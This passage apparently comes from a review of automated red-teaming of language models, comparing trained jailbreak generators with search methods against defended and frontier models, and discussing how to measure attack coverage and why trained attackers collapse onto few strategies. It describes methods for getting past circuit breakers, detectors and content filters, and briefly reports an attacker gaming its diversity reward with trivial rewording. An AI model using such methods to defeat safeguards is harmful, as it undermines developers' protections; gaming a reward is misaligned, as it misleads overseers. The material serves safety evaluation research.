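| Vicuna-7B | 56.7% | 93.3% | 99.1% |
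| Vicuna-13B | 48.7% | 81.1% | 95.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.6% | 97.1% | 100% |
| Llama-2-7B | 8.0% | 17.6% | 23.7% |
| Llama-2-7B, with initial fitting on Vicuna-13B | 23.4% | 48.4% | 23.7% |

On Vicuna-7B, GCG's success rate was 42 percentage points higher than the generator's when the generator had one attempt, and 6 points higher when it had ten. On Llama-2-7B, GCG usually failed. A generator first trained on an easier target matched GCG's success rate there with one attempt and doubled it with ten. When Paulus and colleagues used a stricter judge, success rates fell by 10–15%, but the ranking of the methods did not change.

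### A comparison on defended models

IHO's developers tested more attackers and stronger defences. They took 100 harmful behaviours from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, training on 60 and holding back 40. Both groups covered the same ten categories of harm. Each method could draw up to 512 responses from the target model per behaviour, except standard PAIR, which used 90. A behaviour counted as broken if any response scored above 0.8 on StrongREJECT, the judge that also supplied IHO's training signal.

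The targets included ordinary Qwen and Llama models and several hardened ones. Some of the hardened models had circuit breakers, and others had adversarial training. In some tests a separate detector also read the prompts and responses and replaced harmful output with a refusal. These are the results on the 40 held-out behaviours:

| Target | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | AmpleGCG | Jailbreak-R1 | IHO |
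|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82% | 57% | 60% | 25% | 88% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 60% | 20% | 72% | 0% | 68% | 80% |
| Circuit breakers | 0% | 5% | 12% | 0% | 17% | 72% |
| Circuit breakers and detector | – | 3% | 7% | 0% | 10% | 57% |
| Latent adversarial training | 10% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 38% | 45% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 0% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 53% |

The learned attackers AmpleGCG, Jailbreak-R1 and IHO had success rates ranging from 0% to 80% on Llama-3-8B. AmpleGCG, which was trained on GCG's successful attacks, scored 0%, while GCG broke 60% of the behaviours on that model. AmpleGCG had no feedback from Llama-3-8B, so the 60-point difference combines its amortization gap with any loss from transferring to a new target. A tester who used only AmpleGCG would conclude that Llama-3-8B was extremely robust.

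IHO's lead is largest on the model with circuit breakers and much smaller on undefended models. Each held-out behaviour accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so IHO's advantage over best-of-N on Llama-3-8B is about three behaviours. On the 60 training behaviours, IHO and best-of-N tied at 73%, and Jailbreak-R1 beat IHO on Qwen-2.5-7B by 92% to 87%.

The size of the lead also depends on the judge. On circuit breakers, the untrained diffusion attacker scored 25% and IHO 72% under StrongREJECT, compared with 50% and 60% under a second judge, HarmBench. HarmBench may have overrated the untrained attacker, or IHO may have partly learned to write attacks that StrongREJECT scores highly. IHO scored clearly higher under both judges on the two models with adversarial training, where the HarmBench scores rose from 33% to 53% and from 28% to 53%. On Llama-3-8B, both attackers scored 88% under HarmBench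 after 512 attempts, though IHO's attacks tended to score higher or succeed sooner.

### What the budget left out

IHO's stated test budget of 512 generations per behaviour excludes the 92,160 queries it made to the same target during training. Those queries come to three times the test budget for each training behaviour. The held-out results are a fairer comparison because IHO had not trained on those behaviours, although it had still learned how the target's defences worked.

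IHO's developers let GCG far exceed its nominal budget but scored only the last 512 target responses. They ran it for 500 steps with 50 responses at each, or 25,000 in total. The scored responses came from roughly the final ten steps, so an attack that worked earlier and then disappeared wouldn't count.

How PAIR was run matters more for judging iterative search. The standard version had only three rounds, so it could revise an attack at most twice per conversation. To use the full budget of 512 queries, the developers ran a second version with 512 parallel conversations of one round each. The attacker in that version never sees a response before writing its attack, so this is repeated sampling rather than iterative search. It broke 12% of the held-out behaviours on circuit breakers. This comparison doesn't show how many an iterative search would have broken if it had used the same 512 queries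 to revise its attacks over many rounds.

Revision may have helped, judging by another score the developers calculated, which averages success over every threshold from 0 to 1 and every budget up to 512. On circuit breakers, IHO scored 0.80 and the one-round version of PAIR scored 0.62, a far smaller difference than 72% against 12%. PAIR was evidently getting many responses that were somewhat harmful but fell short of the 0.8 threshold, and a search that used those responses to revise its prompts could have improved on them.

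The results support the claim that a trained generator can beat gradient-based search on defended models and that it can beat a short search by a small language model, but they don't show that it beats a long one. IHO's developers rate the attacks of Nasr and colleagues (2025), which people adapted to each defence using a great deal of computation, as more harmful than their own.

### New behaviours and new targets

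IHO lost little or no effectiveness on new behaviours. Against circuit breakers, it succeeded on 62% of the training behaviours and 72% of the held-out ones. The held-out behaviours were probably easier, since the other methods tended to do better on them too. Both groups covered the same ten categories, so the test shows that IHO can handle new requests of a familiar type, but not how it would perform on a type of harm missing from training.

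AdvPrompter's success rate dropped more on new requests. With one attempt per request on Vicuna-7B, it fell from 56.7% on training requests to 33.4% on new ones. With ten attempts, it fell only from 93.3% to 87.5%, so a tester who reports only the success rate over many attempts could miss most of the drop.

Changing the target model is riskier. IHO's attackers transferred well between models of similar robustness, but attackers trained on weak models failed against much more robust ones. Attackers trained on robust models also did worse on weak models than attackers trained on similarly weak ones. IHO's developers think that an attacker trained on a robust model adapts to defences that a weaker model doesn't have. Training on the most robust model available therefore doesn't produce the best attacker for every target.

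If a developer reuses an attacker on a new release and its success rate falls from 60% of behaviours to 10%, the new model may be that much safer, or the attacker may have learned attacks specific to the old model. The developer can find out by retraining the attacker on the new model. If the success rate climbs back to 50%, most of the apparent improvement came from using an attacker trained on the old model.

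Transfer can also work well. Against GLM-5.3-Flash, the commercial model behind an undisclosed content filter, an attacker trained on Qwen-2.5-32B broke 92.5% of behaviours within 128 attempts, and one trained on GLM itself broke 85%. The untrained diffusion attacker broke 27.5% and Jailbreak-R1 broke 22.5%. The developers ran no iterative search on GLM, partly because of the cost, so these figures don't show whether learned attackers or iterative search is stronger there.

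### When training pays for itself

Training is worthwhile if the attacker saves enough on each behaviour to cover what it cost to train. If training costs T, a search costs s per behaviour, and the trained generator costs g per behaviour, then the break-even number of behaviours is

N = T / (s − g).

Paulus and colleagues report the times needed to calculate when training AdvPrompter becomes faster than running a separate GCG search for each behaviour. Training on a 7-billion-parameter target took 972 minutes on average (16 hours and 12 minutes), and each GCG search took 20.6 minutes. The trained generator needs one or two seconds per attack, so ten attacks on a behaviour take at most a third of a minute. The break-even point is 972 / (20.6 − 0.3), or about 48 behaviours. Training used two graphics processors, so if each GCG search ran on one, the break-even point in processor time is about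 96 behaviours.

This calculation assumes that a generated attack can fully replace a searched one, but often it can't. A cautious tester might run the generator first and then search on every behaviour it failed to break. If the generator breaks a share r of the behaviours, the saving per behaviour falls to rs − g. On Vicuna-7B, where r was 87.5% on new requests with ten attempts, the break-even point rises only to about 55 behaviours. On Llama-2-7B, where r was 7.7% without the initial fitting, it rises to nearly 800. The break-even point is higher for a robust target because the tester still has to search on almost every behaviour.

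Measured in target queries rather than time, IHO's advantage depends on which search it is compared with. GCG needs about 256,000 queries per behaviour by the count given earlier, so IHO, which takes 92,160 queries to train, uses fewer in total even for a single behaviour. PAIR needs at most 90 per behaviour, so a tester who draws 512 attacks from IHO for each behaviour will never save queries compared with PAIR, and can justify the extra queries only by the higher success rate. Drawing fewer attacks can make IHO the more efficient choice if there are enough behaviours to test. IHO needed 11 samples to reach a success rate of 30%, and at 11 samples per behaviour its total query count, including training, would match PAIR's after about 1,170 behaviours.

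The efficiency ranking in *All you need to break LLMs* excludes the fixed computation for training IHO and for the optimisation that produces GCG's attacks. It therefore compares only the computation needed to use each method once it has been set up. That is the right measure for a tester who downloads a trained attacker and uses it unchanged. A developer who has to retrain the attacker for every release spends T on training each time, and has to test enough behaviours per release to justify it.

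### Search against frontier models

The evidence on the newest commercial models is better for search than for trained generators. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, attacked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. None of the study's four types of attack used a trained attacker. The strongest was Tree of Attacks with Pruning, in which an attacker model writes several candidate prompts, develops those whose responses score well, and drops the others. A response counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models from different companies judged it harmful.

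| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (partial coverage) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| One persuasive rewording, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

In the table, a whole tree search counts as one attempt, however many prompts it sends, while each of the six fixed disguises counts as a separate attempt. The disguises succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8. If every success was on a different request, they worked on about 1% of requests, which is six times the rate in the table but still far below the rate for tree search.

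Feedback helped much more on some targets than on others. On Fable 5, tree search was about twelve times as successful as persuasion, which writes its attack in one pass. On Fable 5.1, the two were almost equally successful. In the tree searches, about half of the recorded successes against each Fable model came at the first step. In the usual form of tree search, the attacker has not yet seen a response at that step, so those successes did not depend on revision. A strong one-pass generator might therefore do well on these models, though this can't be confirmed from Franco's results.

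The rates are less useful for ranking the three models. Franco used a newer attacker model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two, so a higher success rate could reflect a better attacker. Fable 5 returned no response to 44% of the prompts in the tree-search and persuasion tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among the tree-search prompts that these two models answered, attacks succeeded at nearly equal rates of about 10%. A blocked response still counts as resistance in a release test, but it may come from a safeguard other than the model's own training. The ranking also depends on how many of the five judge votes an attack needs to count as a success. Opus 4.8 is the least robust if one vote is enough, and Fable 5.1 is if four are needed.

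The judges reviewed only responses that an automated scorer had already flagged during the attack, so they could remove successes from the count but not add any that the scorer had missed. About a fifth of the confirmed successes opened with refusing, defensive or educational language before giving the harmful content, so reading only the start of each response would have missed more successes.

Franco's attackers were open models with roughly 30 billion parameters. Anthropic has since used a much more capable model for the search. In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) say that Anthropic's system, Anvil, uses Claude to search autonomously for jailbreaks and to design better safeguards. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reported Anthropic's results in *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026).

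In biosecurity tests, Anvil found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in 23 of 24 test combinations and matched them in the other. The human testers in one bug bounty spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for only one of eight test questions, and weaker ones for three others. In cybersecurity tests, Anvil broke the safeguards in all 24 combinations of task and model, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours. It also found its first substantial leak of a model's reasoning after 435 requests, whereas human experts needed about 102,200.

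The last comparison rests on a single discovery, and the number of requests before a first success varies a lot by chance. Even so, if each request had the same chance of success for both, Anvil would come out ahead by a factor of 235 only about once in 236 times. Anthropic produced all of these results on its own systems, and 智东西 reports comparisons with people, not with a trained generator or a simpler search.

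Anvil suggests that results for iterative search go out of date as the models running the search improve. IHO's developers ran PAIR with an 8-billion-parameter attacker, and PAIR's poor results partly reflect that model's limits. A developer can put a better model into a search and start testing the same day, but has to retrain a learned generator to improve it.

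## How coverage is measured

Coverage is the share of a target's distinct failures that an attacker finds. Testers use an attacker because they don't already have a list of every failure, so they don't know the total needed to calculate coverage. A tester who has found 20 kinds of attack that work on a real target may have found nearly all of them or a tiny share, and the test results could look the same either way.

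Researchers measure coverage through proxies that they can count or estimate from the attacks they have. These proxies measure different things, and an attacker that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Behaviours and policies broken

The simplest substitute for the unknown list of failures is a known list of behaviours. Coverage is then the share of those behaviours that an attacker elicits at least once. The JailbreakBench comparisons in the previous section used this measure. Because people wrote the list, a score of 100% means only that the attacker elicited every behaviour they thought to test.

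*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives two more reasons against fixed lists. A list of specific requests goes out of date when a company changes its rules, and a developer can train a model to refuse the listed requests without making it safer in general. The paper replaces the list with 14 broad policies from Llama Guard, covering categories such as violent crimes, privacy and elections. The attacker reads a policy and may choose any request that would violate it.

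If x_p is the number of unique successful prompts found for policy p, and P is the number of policies, their measure is

coverage = (1/P) Σ_p 1[x_p > N],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. They set N at 1,000 for a budget of 10,000 generated prompts, so a policy counts as covered only if more than 10% of the prompts are unique successes. A single success isn't enough, and neither are 900.

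The target answers each prompt five times, and the prompt counts as a success only if the judge finds all five answers unsafe. A prompt that produces an unsafe answer 80% of the time passes that test about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), and one that works half the time passes about 3% of the time. These rules suit a developer who wants a large supply of reliable attacks. In a release test, they could cause testers to miss a policy that the target violates several hundred times.

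The coverage score depends heavily on the attacker. Against Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker covered 9 of 14 policies (64.3%) before it was fine-tuned on its own successes and 13 (92.9%) after. The target had not changed, so the original attacker had missed failures in at least four policies. The score also depends on the target. Before fine-tuning, the same attacker covered 78.6% of policies on several Qwen and Mistral models. Hu and colleagues note that higher coverage can mean either a better attacker or a less safe target.

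Broad categories also hide gaps. Llama Guard's category for non-violent crimes includes fraud, theft, drug offences, illegal weapons and hacking. An attacker that chooses its own requests could write a thousand prompts about fraud and none about hacking, and the category would still count as covered.

### How different the attacks look

Another approach is to measure how much the attacks differ from one another, on the assumption that varied attacks find varied failures. The crudest version compares wording. Hu and colleagues use one to stop trivial edits from counting as new successes. They list the pairs of neighbouring tokens in each prompt and calculate

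similarity(x, y) = |B(x) ∩ B(y)| / |B(x) ∪ B(y)|,

where B(x) is the set of pairs in prompt x. A prompt is unique if its similarity to every earlier success is below one third, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples.

If each word is a token, "the cat sat on the mat" and "the cat sat on the rug" share four of their six distinct word pairs, so the second sentence would count as a duplicate. "A feline rested upon the mat" shares only one of nine pairs with the first sentence and would count as unique, although it means the same thing. Attackers can exploit this. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a report by RL-Hammer's developers that their attacker, which was trained by reinforcement learning, earned rewards for variety by changing its capitalisation and wording or adding irrelevant text, while reusing the same strategy.

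Embeddings get past the wording to some extent. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. For n attacks, the average distance between them is

D = (2 / (n(n − 1))) Σ_{i<j} [1 − cos(e_i, e_j)],

where e_i is the embedding of attack i and the cosine is 1 for two lists that point the same way. But an attack contains both a forbidden request and a strategy for getting it answered, and D doesn't separate them.

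In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the request and the strategy each affect the similarity between prompts. They had a language model combine 50 harmful requests with strategies from two published lists, then compared the resulting prompts. With one embedding model and one of the lists, prompts that shared both request and strategy had an average similarity of 0.717. Changing only the strategy lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the request lowered it to 0.347. Across both lists and two embedding models, a new strategy reduced similarity by 0.07 to 0.13 and a new request by 0.28 to 0.37. An attacker that used one strategy on 50 requests would therefore look more diverse than one that used 50 strategies on a single request.

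Song and colleagues correct for this with a linear transformation that removes from the embeddings whatever a linear model could use to identify the request, then recalculate the distances. The scores below are for four of the ten attackers they compared on AdvBench, a public list of harmful requests. CoFiBreak, their own attacker, spreads each attack over several messages. Each score is half the distance, so scores run from 0 to 1.

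| Attacker | Average distance (rank) | With the request removed (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 0.408 (1st) | 0.259 (3rd) |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 0.406 (2nd) | 0.193 (8th) |
| CoFiBreak | 0.372 (joint 5th) | 0.363 (1st) |
| ADV-LLM | 0.305 (10th) | 0.004 (10th) |

Almost all of ADV-LLM's apparent variety came from the list of requests it was given. After correcting for the requests, Jailbreak-R1 fell from second place to eighth and CoFiBreak rose to first. CoFiBreak's rise is weaker evidence because its training rewarded distance between embeddings after a similar correction, although the evaluation used a different embedding model. The correction is incomplete, since it removes only the effects of the requests that a linear model can detect.

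Comparing attacks on the same behaviour is a simpler way to keep the request from dominating. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, does this with a ratio,

retention = Σ_b D_b(trained) / Σ_b D_b(untrained),

where D_b is the average distance between an attacker's prompts for behaviour b. In three training runs the ratio ended between 0.61 and 0.63, while the attackers' success rates rose. This is good evidence that training narrowed the attacks, but the yardstick is the untrained attacker's variety, not the target's failures. Early in one run the ratio reached 1.66, which doesn't mean that the attacker was then finding 66% more kinds of failure.

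Even with a perfect embedding, these scores describe the attacker's prompts whether or not they worked, so an attacker could score well with varied prompts that all fail. In one experiment, Song and colleagues rewarded variety without requiring a minimum level of success. The diversity score rose from 0.26 to 0.32, but the success rate on single attempts fell from 67% to 41%. Calculating distances only among successful attacks avoids this problem, though a developer still learns an average distance rather than how many different flaws there are to fix.

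### Counting successful strategies

A tester can get closer to the number of flaws by labeling each successful attack with its strategy and counting the labels. Song and colleagues did this with a list of 397 strategies that Dabas and colleagues had drawn up from earlier jailbreaks. For each message in an attack, a program retrieved the 20 closest entries, and a language model chose those that applied. The model had to support each choice with a quotation of at least 15 characters from the message. One attack could receive several labels.

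An attacker with more successes has more chances to show a new strategy, so the raw counts need adjusting. Song and colleagues used rarefaction, a method from ecology for comparing surveys of different sizes. They put each attacker's successes in random order 80 times and averaged how many strategies had appeared after each number of successes. The average has an exact form. If strategy k appears in m_k of m successes, the expected number of strategies in a random n of them is

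S(n) = Σ_k [1 − C(m − m_k, n) / C(m, n)].

This is the earlier formula for success within n attempts, applied to each strategy and summed. On three commercial models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many strategies as SEMA, the baseline for this comparison, at equal numbers of successes.

Comparing attackers at the same number of successes ignores their strength. An attacker that needs 100,000 attempts to collect 100 successes is treated the same as one that needs 200 attempts. A tester with a fixed budget should also compare the counts at equal numbers of attempts, since an attacker that rarely succeeds may find few failures within the budget, even if they are varied.

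The count also depends on which categories the list's author chose. CoFiBreak's training used only seven, including "gradual escalation" and "obfuscation and encoding". An attacker could use all seven and still miss most of the 397. Tava assigns each successful attack to the nearest of seven descriptions, or to "Other" if none is close enough. Ten new strategies could all end up in "Other" and count as one, or be mistaken for strategies already on the list.

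Some of the 397 entries on the list describe what the attacker asks for, such as one for requests for suppliers of illicit goods and another for asking directly for help with something illegal. Two attacks can therefore count as different strategies because they ask for different things, even if they get past the target's defences in the same way. A developer who wants to know how many defences to repair would need to group the attacks by the weakness they exploit.

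Clustering measures coverage without a fixed list. Hu and colleagues group up to 1,000 successful prompts per policy by their embeddings and count the clusters. In their tests, the attacker that covered 92.9% of the policies averaged 182 clusters per policy. Another version, fine-tuned on examples with near-duplicates removed, covered about 86% of the policies but averaged 346 clusters. They call the clusters topics, which fits because Song and colleagues' results suggest that embeddings mostly separate prompts by what they request. The number of clusters also depends on how close two prompts must be to share one.

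Counts of successful strategies apply only to the model that was attacked. Among Song and colleagues' successful attacks, the most common strategy was a fictional setting on GPT-5-mini and a request for step-by-step instructions on Claude Opus 4.6. The ten most common strategies made up only 47–55% of strategy uses on each model, so an attacker limited to a few strategies would miss much of what works.

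### Explaining attacks from another source

Every measure so far starts from the attacker's own output or from a list. A tester can instead take a family of attacks that was not used in training and measure recall, the share of them that the attacker could have found. The total number of attacks is known, and they come from someone else's ideas about how to break the target.

It is hard to decide when an attacker has "found" a held-out attack, because the attacker will almost never write the same text. He et al. instead check whether the strategies it has already used explain the held-out attack. They study indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for its user. Their method has four steps.

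1. A language model reads each injection that worked and describes how it drew the agent away from the user's task, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. An algorithm converts the descriptions into embeddings and learns a small dictionary of components from which it can approximately rebuild them. A language model then writes a description of each component.
3. For a held-out injection, the algorithm looks for a few components that together rebuild its description. If x is the embedding of that description and D is now the dictionary, it chooses weights γ that minimise ½‖x − Dγ‖² + λ Σ_k |γ_k|. The first term measures the error, and the second keeps most of the weights at zero.
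4. A language model reads the components with the largest weights and rates from 1 to 5 how completely they explain the held-out injection. He and colleagues rescale the rating to run from 0 to 1.

He et al. used ChatInject, a set of injections that imitate chat formatting, as their held-out family. They rebuilt the dictionary every 25 training steps from all the successful attacks so far. RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20 on a Qwen model and 0.35 on a Llama model. PISmith, another trained attacker, stayed flat or declined after the first two rebuilds. Their own attacker, PIPETTE-Red, reached about 0.60 on the Qwen model and 0.77 on the Llama model.

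The decline in PISmith's score shows a flaw in the measure. Each dictionary was built from every earlier success plus some new ones, so the set of strategies PISmith had found could only grow. He et al. suggest that repeated strategies may have dominated the dictionary and crowded out rarer ones. If so, an attacker can lose credit for strategies it found because it used others too often.

An average of 0.60 could mean that the dictionary explained 60% of the injections fully or all of them partly, so it isn't the same as a recall of 60%. An attacker may also use every component of an attack but never combine them in the way that works.

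PIPETTE-Red has an advantage here similar to CoFiBreak's, because its training rewarded successful injections that the current dictionary explained poorly. The test on ChatInject is still informative because those injections came from another source, but it covers only one family of attacks. A tester who held out foreign-language attacks, for example, could get a different ranking.

### Estimating what remains unseen

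Ecologists have also long had to measure coverage without knowing the total. A rainforest survey catches some species many times and others once, and misses an unknown number. The species caught once provide information about those not caught at all. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) recounts that I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked on a similar problem while breaking German Enigma ciphers. Their solution is now called the Good–Turing estimate.

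Suppose a fixed generator's successes are independent draws, each using one strategy, and strategy k turns up with probability p_k. It is still unseen after n successes with probability (1 − p_k)^n. The expected chance that the next success uses a new strategy is therefore

U_n = Σ_k p_k (1 − p_k)^n.

The tester doesn't know any p_k, but can count the strategies seen exactly once. In n + 1 successes, strategy k appears exactly once with probability (n + 1) p_k (1 − p_k)^n, because its one appearance could come at any of n + 1 positions. Adding this up over all strategies gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by n + 1 gives U_n. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting in language models, states the same identity. With a large sample, one extra draw hardly matters, so the estimate is

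U ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of strategies seen once in n successes.

If we set aside one of the n successes at random, the chance that its strategy appears nowhere among the rest is exactly f₁/n. Treating that success as a stand-in for the next one, we can use f₁/n to estimate the chance that the next success will use a strategy not yet seen.

If a tester finds 12 strategies exactly once each in 1,000 successes, an estimated 12/1,000, or 1.2%, of further successes should reveal a new strategy, at least at first. If those 1,000 successes took 20,000 attempts, the estimated chance of finding a new strategy on each attempt is 12/20,000, or 0.06%.

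The count of 12 is subject to chance, and if it varies like a Poisson count, a 95% interval for the unseen share runs from about 0.6% to 2.1%. Guarantees that hold for any set of probabilities are much looser. According to a bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), the true unseen share exceeds its expected value by more than ε with probability at most e^(−ε²n). With 1,000 successes, that allows an excess of up to 5.5 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing this to one point takes about 30,000 successes.

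*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these methods to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find bugs. It treats each route that an input takes through the program's code as a species. In one test on an image-processing library, the fuzzer had run 63.6 million inputs after 12 hours, and 447 routes had appeared exactly once. The chance that the next input would take a new route was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had run 124.8 million inputs, 95 routes had appeared exactly once, and the chance was below one in a million.

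The fuzzer had found no crashes. Böhme counts a crashing route as a separate species, so a first crash would also be a new species. The estimated chance that the next input reveals a new species is therefore an upper bound on the chance that it causes a crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) describes the same use. The method works because Böhme classifies every input, including the harmless ones, whereas a tester who labels only successful attacks has no data for the estimate until an attack succeeds.

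A small unseen share can still contain many strategies. The 1.2% in the example might be one strategy that the sample missed or a hundred that each appear about once in 8,000 successes. Böhme uses another ecological formula, Chao1, to estimate how many species remain unseen. The estimate is roughly f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of species seen exactly once and exactly twice. With 12 strategies seen once and 4 seen twice, it gives about 18 unseen strategies.

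This second estimate is less reliable. After 24 hours, the fuzzer had found an estimated 97.9% of the routes it could reach, which implies a total of about 5,200. After a week it had found 5,392 and the estimated total was 5,408, which would put the first day's share at only about 94%. The estimate also assumes independent draws, but the fuzzer builds new inputs from earlier ones that found new routes. Böhme still found the estimates reasonably accurate across six programs. A generator with fixed weights fits the assumption better, while an iterative search has the same problem as the fuzzer.

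Labelling errors can greatly inflate the estimate. If a labelling model assigns 1% of 1,000 successes to wrong entries scattered over a list of 397, it could create nearly ten false strategies that each appear once, so most of the 12 such strategies in the example could be mistakes. Finer categories also raise the estimate, because they split common strategies into rare ones.

The calculation covers only strategies that the generator can produce, which is its most serious limit. Böhme states the same restriction for fuzzing, where statistical claims apply only to inputs that the fuzzer can generate. A strategy the generator never writes has p_k = 0 and adds nothing to U_n, however well it would work on the target. If an attacker uses the same trick in all 1,000 successes, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate. The tester can conclude that more samples from this generator would probably reveal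 little that is new, but not that the target has no other flaws. Finding any other flaws takes a different source of attacks, and comparing what two attackers find can give some idea of how many both have missed.

### Two attackers, five scores

Coverage measures can give very different results for the same attackers, as an invented test shows. Attackers C and D each make 1,000 attempts on each of ten behaviours. C succeeds 500 times on every behaviour, always with the same strategy. D succeeds 100 times on each of three behaviours and never on the other seven. Its 300 successes use 20 strategies, 14 of them 21 times each and the other six once each. The tester also holds out 40 attacks from another source. C's strategy accounts for 4 of them, and D's strategies account for 24.

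Suppose the embedding distance between two attacks on the same behaviour is 0.28 if they share a strategy and 0.35 if they don't, and the distance between two attacks on different behaviours is 0.65 if they share a strategy. These are close to the distances Song and colleagues found. For attacks that share neither behaviour nor strategy, assume 0.70. D uses the same mix of strategies on each behaviour.

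| Measure | C | D | Looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours broken, out of 10 | 10 | 3 | C |
| Average distance between successes | 0.61 | 0.58 | C |
| Distinct successful strategies | 1 | 20 | D |
| Held-out attacks explained, out of 40 | 4 | 24 | D |
| Good–Turing estimate of unseen share | 0% | 2% | C |

C scores better than D on three of the five measures, even though it uses only one trick. Its embedding score is higher only because its successes are spread over more behaviours. If the tester compares attacks on the same behaviour, D scores about 0.35 and C about 0.28. C's Good–Turing estimate is lower because C would produce no other trick, however long it ran.

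C's lead on behaviours is a real advantage, because C showed that the target can fail on seven behaviours where D found no failures. But the size of that lead depends on the counting rule. Under Jailbreak-Zero's threshold, D's score would fall from three to zero, because 100 successes in 1,000 attempts is exactly 10% and the threshold requires more than that.

Averaging the five scores would hide these differences. A table of successes by behaviour and strategy, with the number of attempts and the list of categories, would preserve them and let others who disagree with the categories regroup the failures.

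## Why trained attackers settle on a few kinds of attack

Attacker C in the last example succeeded 5,000 times with a single strategy. Trained attackers often end up relying on similarly few strategies. In an early case, most of the questions written by the strongest attacker that Perez and colleagues trained contained the word "invisible". Researchers call this mode collapse, which means that the attacker's output narrows during training to a few kinds of attack, even if other kinds would also work.

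Trained attackers settle on a few kinds of attack partly because of what training rewards and partly because they learn only from the attacks they happen to write.

### What a perfectly trained attacker would write

Consider again the penalty that developers often add for moving away from the starting model. Let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model writes attack x, π(x) the probability after training, and r(x) the attack's average reward. Training then tries to maximise

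J(π) = Σ π(x) r(x) − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π₀(x)).

The second sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the attacker has moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In this notation, the best solution given earlier is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(x) and substitute the result into J, which gives

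J(π) = β log Z − β Σ π(x) log(π(x) / π*(x)).

The first term doesn't depend on π. The sum is another divergence, which is never negative and equals zero only when π and π* are the same, so J is highest at π*.

For two kinds of attack, A and B, it follows that

π*(A) / π*(B) = [π₀(A) / π₀(B)] × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

If A and B earn the same reward, the last factor is 1 and training leaves their ratio unchanged. Suppose both always succeed and earn 1, while everything else fails and earns 0. A starts at 10% of the attacker's output and B at 0.1%. With β at 0.2, training multiplies the weight of each by e⁵, or about 148. After rescaling, A makes up 93% of the output and B 0.9%, so A is still a hundred times as common as B.

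This would still help a tester. B is now nine times as common, so the chance that 100 attacks include at least one B rises from about 10% to 61%.

B becomes much rarer if it is slightly less reliable and the penalty is weaker. Suppose B succeeds 90% of the time. With β at 0.2, B still makes up 0.6% of the output. With β at 0.02, A is almost 15,000 times as common as B, and a tester who draws 500 attacks has only a 3% chance of seeing B. Tava used a penalty weight of 0.005, at which the formula makes A about 50 billion times as common, so no realistic test would include B. Tava also rescales the rewards, so this figure is only a rough guide to how little such a penalty protects rare attacks.

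### How training loses a rare attack

Real training approaches the best attacker in small steps, and those steps favour attacks that are already common. In the simplest model, the attacker has one adjustable score for each kind of attack, and a higher score makes that kind more likely. Following the gradient of the average reward changes the score of kind k at the rate

π(k) (r(k) − r̄),

where r̄ is the attacker's current average reward. Because of the factor π(k), A's score initially rises a hundred times as fast as B's, even though both always succeed. If there is no penalty and all the failing attacks count as one kind, A reaches 99% of the output by the time 99% of attacks succeed. B has fallen from 0.1% to about 0.03%. A tester drawing 500 attacks would have had a 39% chance of seeing B before training and has a 15% chance after it.

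A penalty would eventually restore the original ratio of a hundred to one, but a weak penalty does this slowly, and the developer may stop training first. A language model doesn't have a separate score for each kind of attack, so these figures only illustrate the tendency.

The calculation also assumes that the attacker learns from every possible attack at each step, but in practice it learns from a sample. Tava's attacker writes 16 attacks on each of 96 behaviours before each update, 1,536 in all. At the starting rates, the sample would contain about 154 examples of A and one or two of B, with a 22% chance of no B at all. Without an example of B, the update can't directly reward it, while rewarding A takes probability away from everything else. If B's share fell to one in a million, 24 rounds of sampling would have less than a 4% chance of producing B even once.

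Luck in the first few samples can also decide which kind of attack takes over. Tava trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization, introduced earlier, which turns each reward into a relative score:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

A successful attack has an advantage of nearly 4 if it is the only success in a group of 16, but only 1 if eight succeed. A single early success can therefore strongly influence what the attacker writes next. Later in training, a group might contain 15 successful attacks of one kind and one of another. All 16 then have an advantage of zero, so the second kind gets no credit for being different.

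### Where the narrowing begins

Tava first tried to reproduce a loss of diversity that Bullwinkel and colleagues had reported. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, was rewarded only for whether its attacks succeeded. After every second attacker update, Tava retrained the target, a small Phi-4 model, to refuse attacks that had worked. The three runs mentioned earlier each had 24 attacker updates. In those runs, the share of behaviours that the attacker elicited on its first attempt rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%, while the variety of its attacks fell by more than a third.

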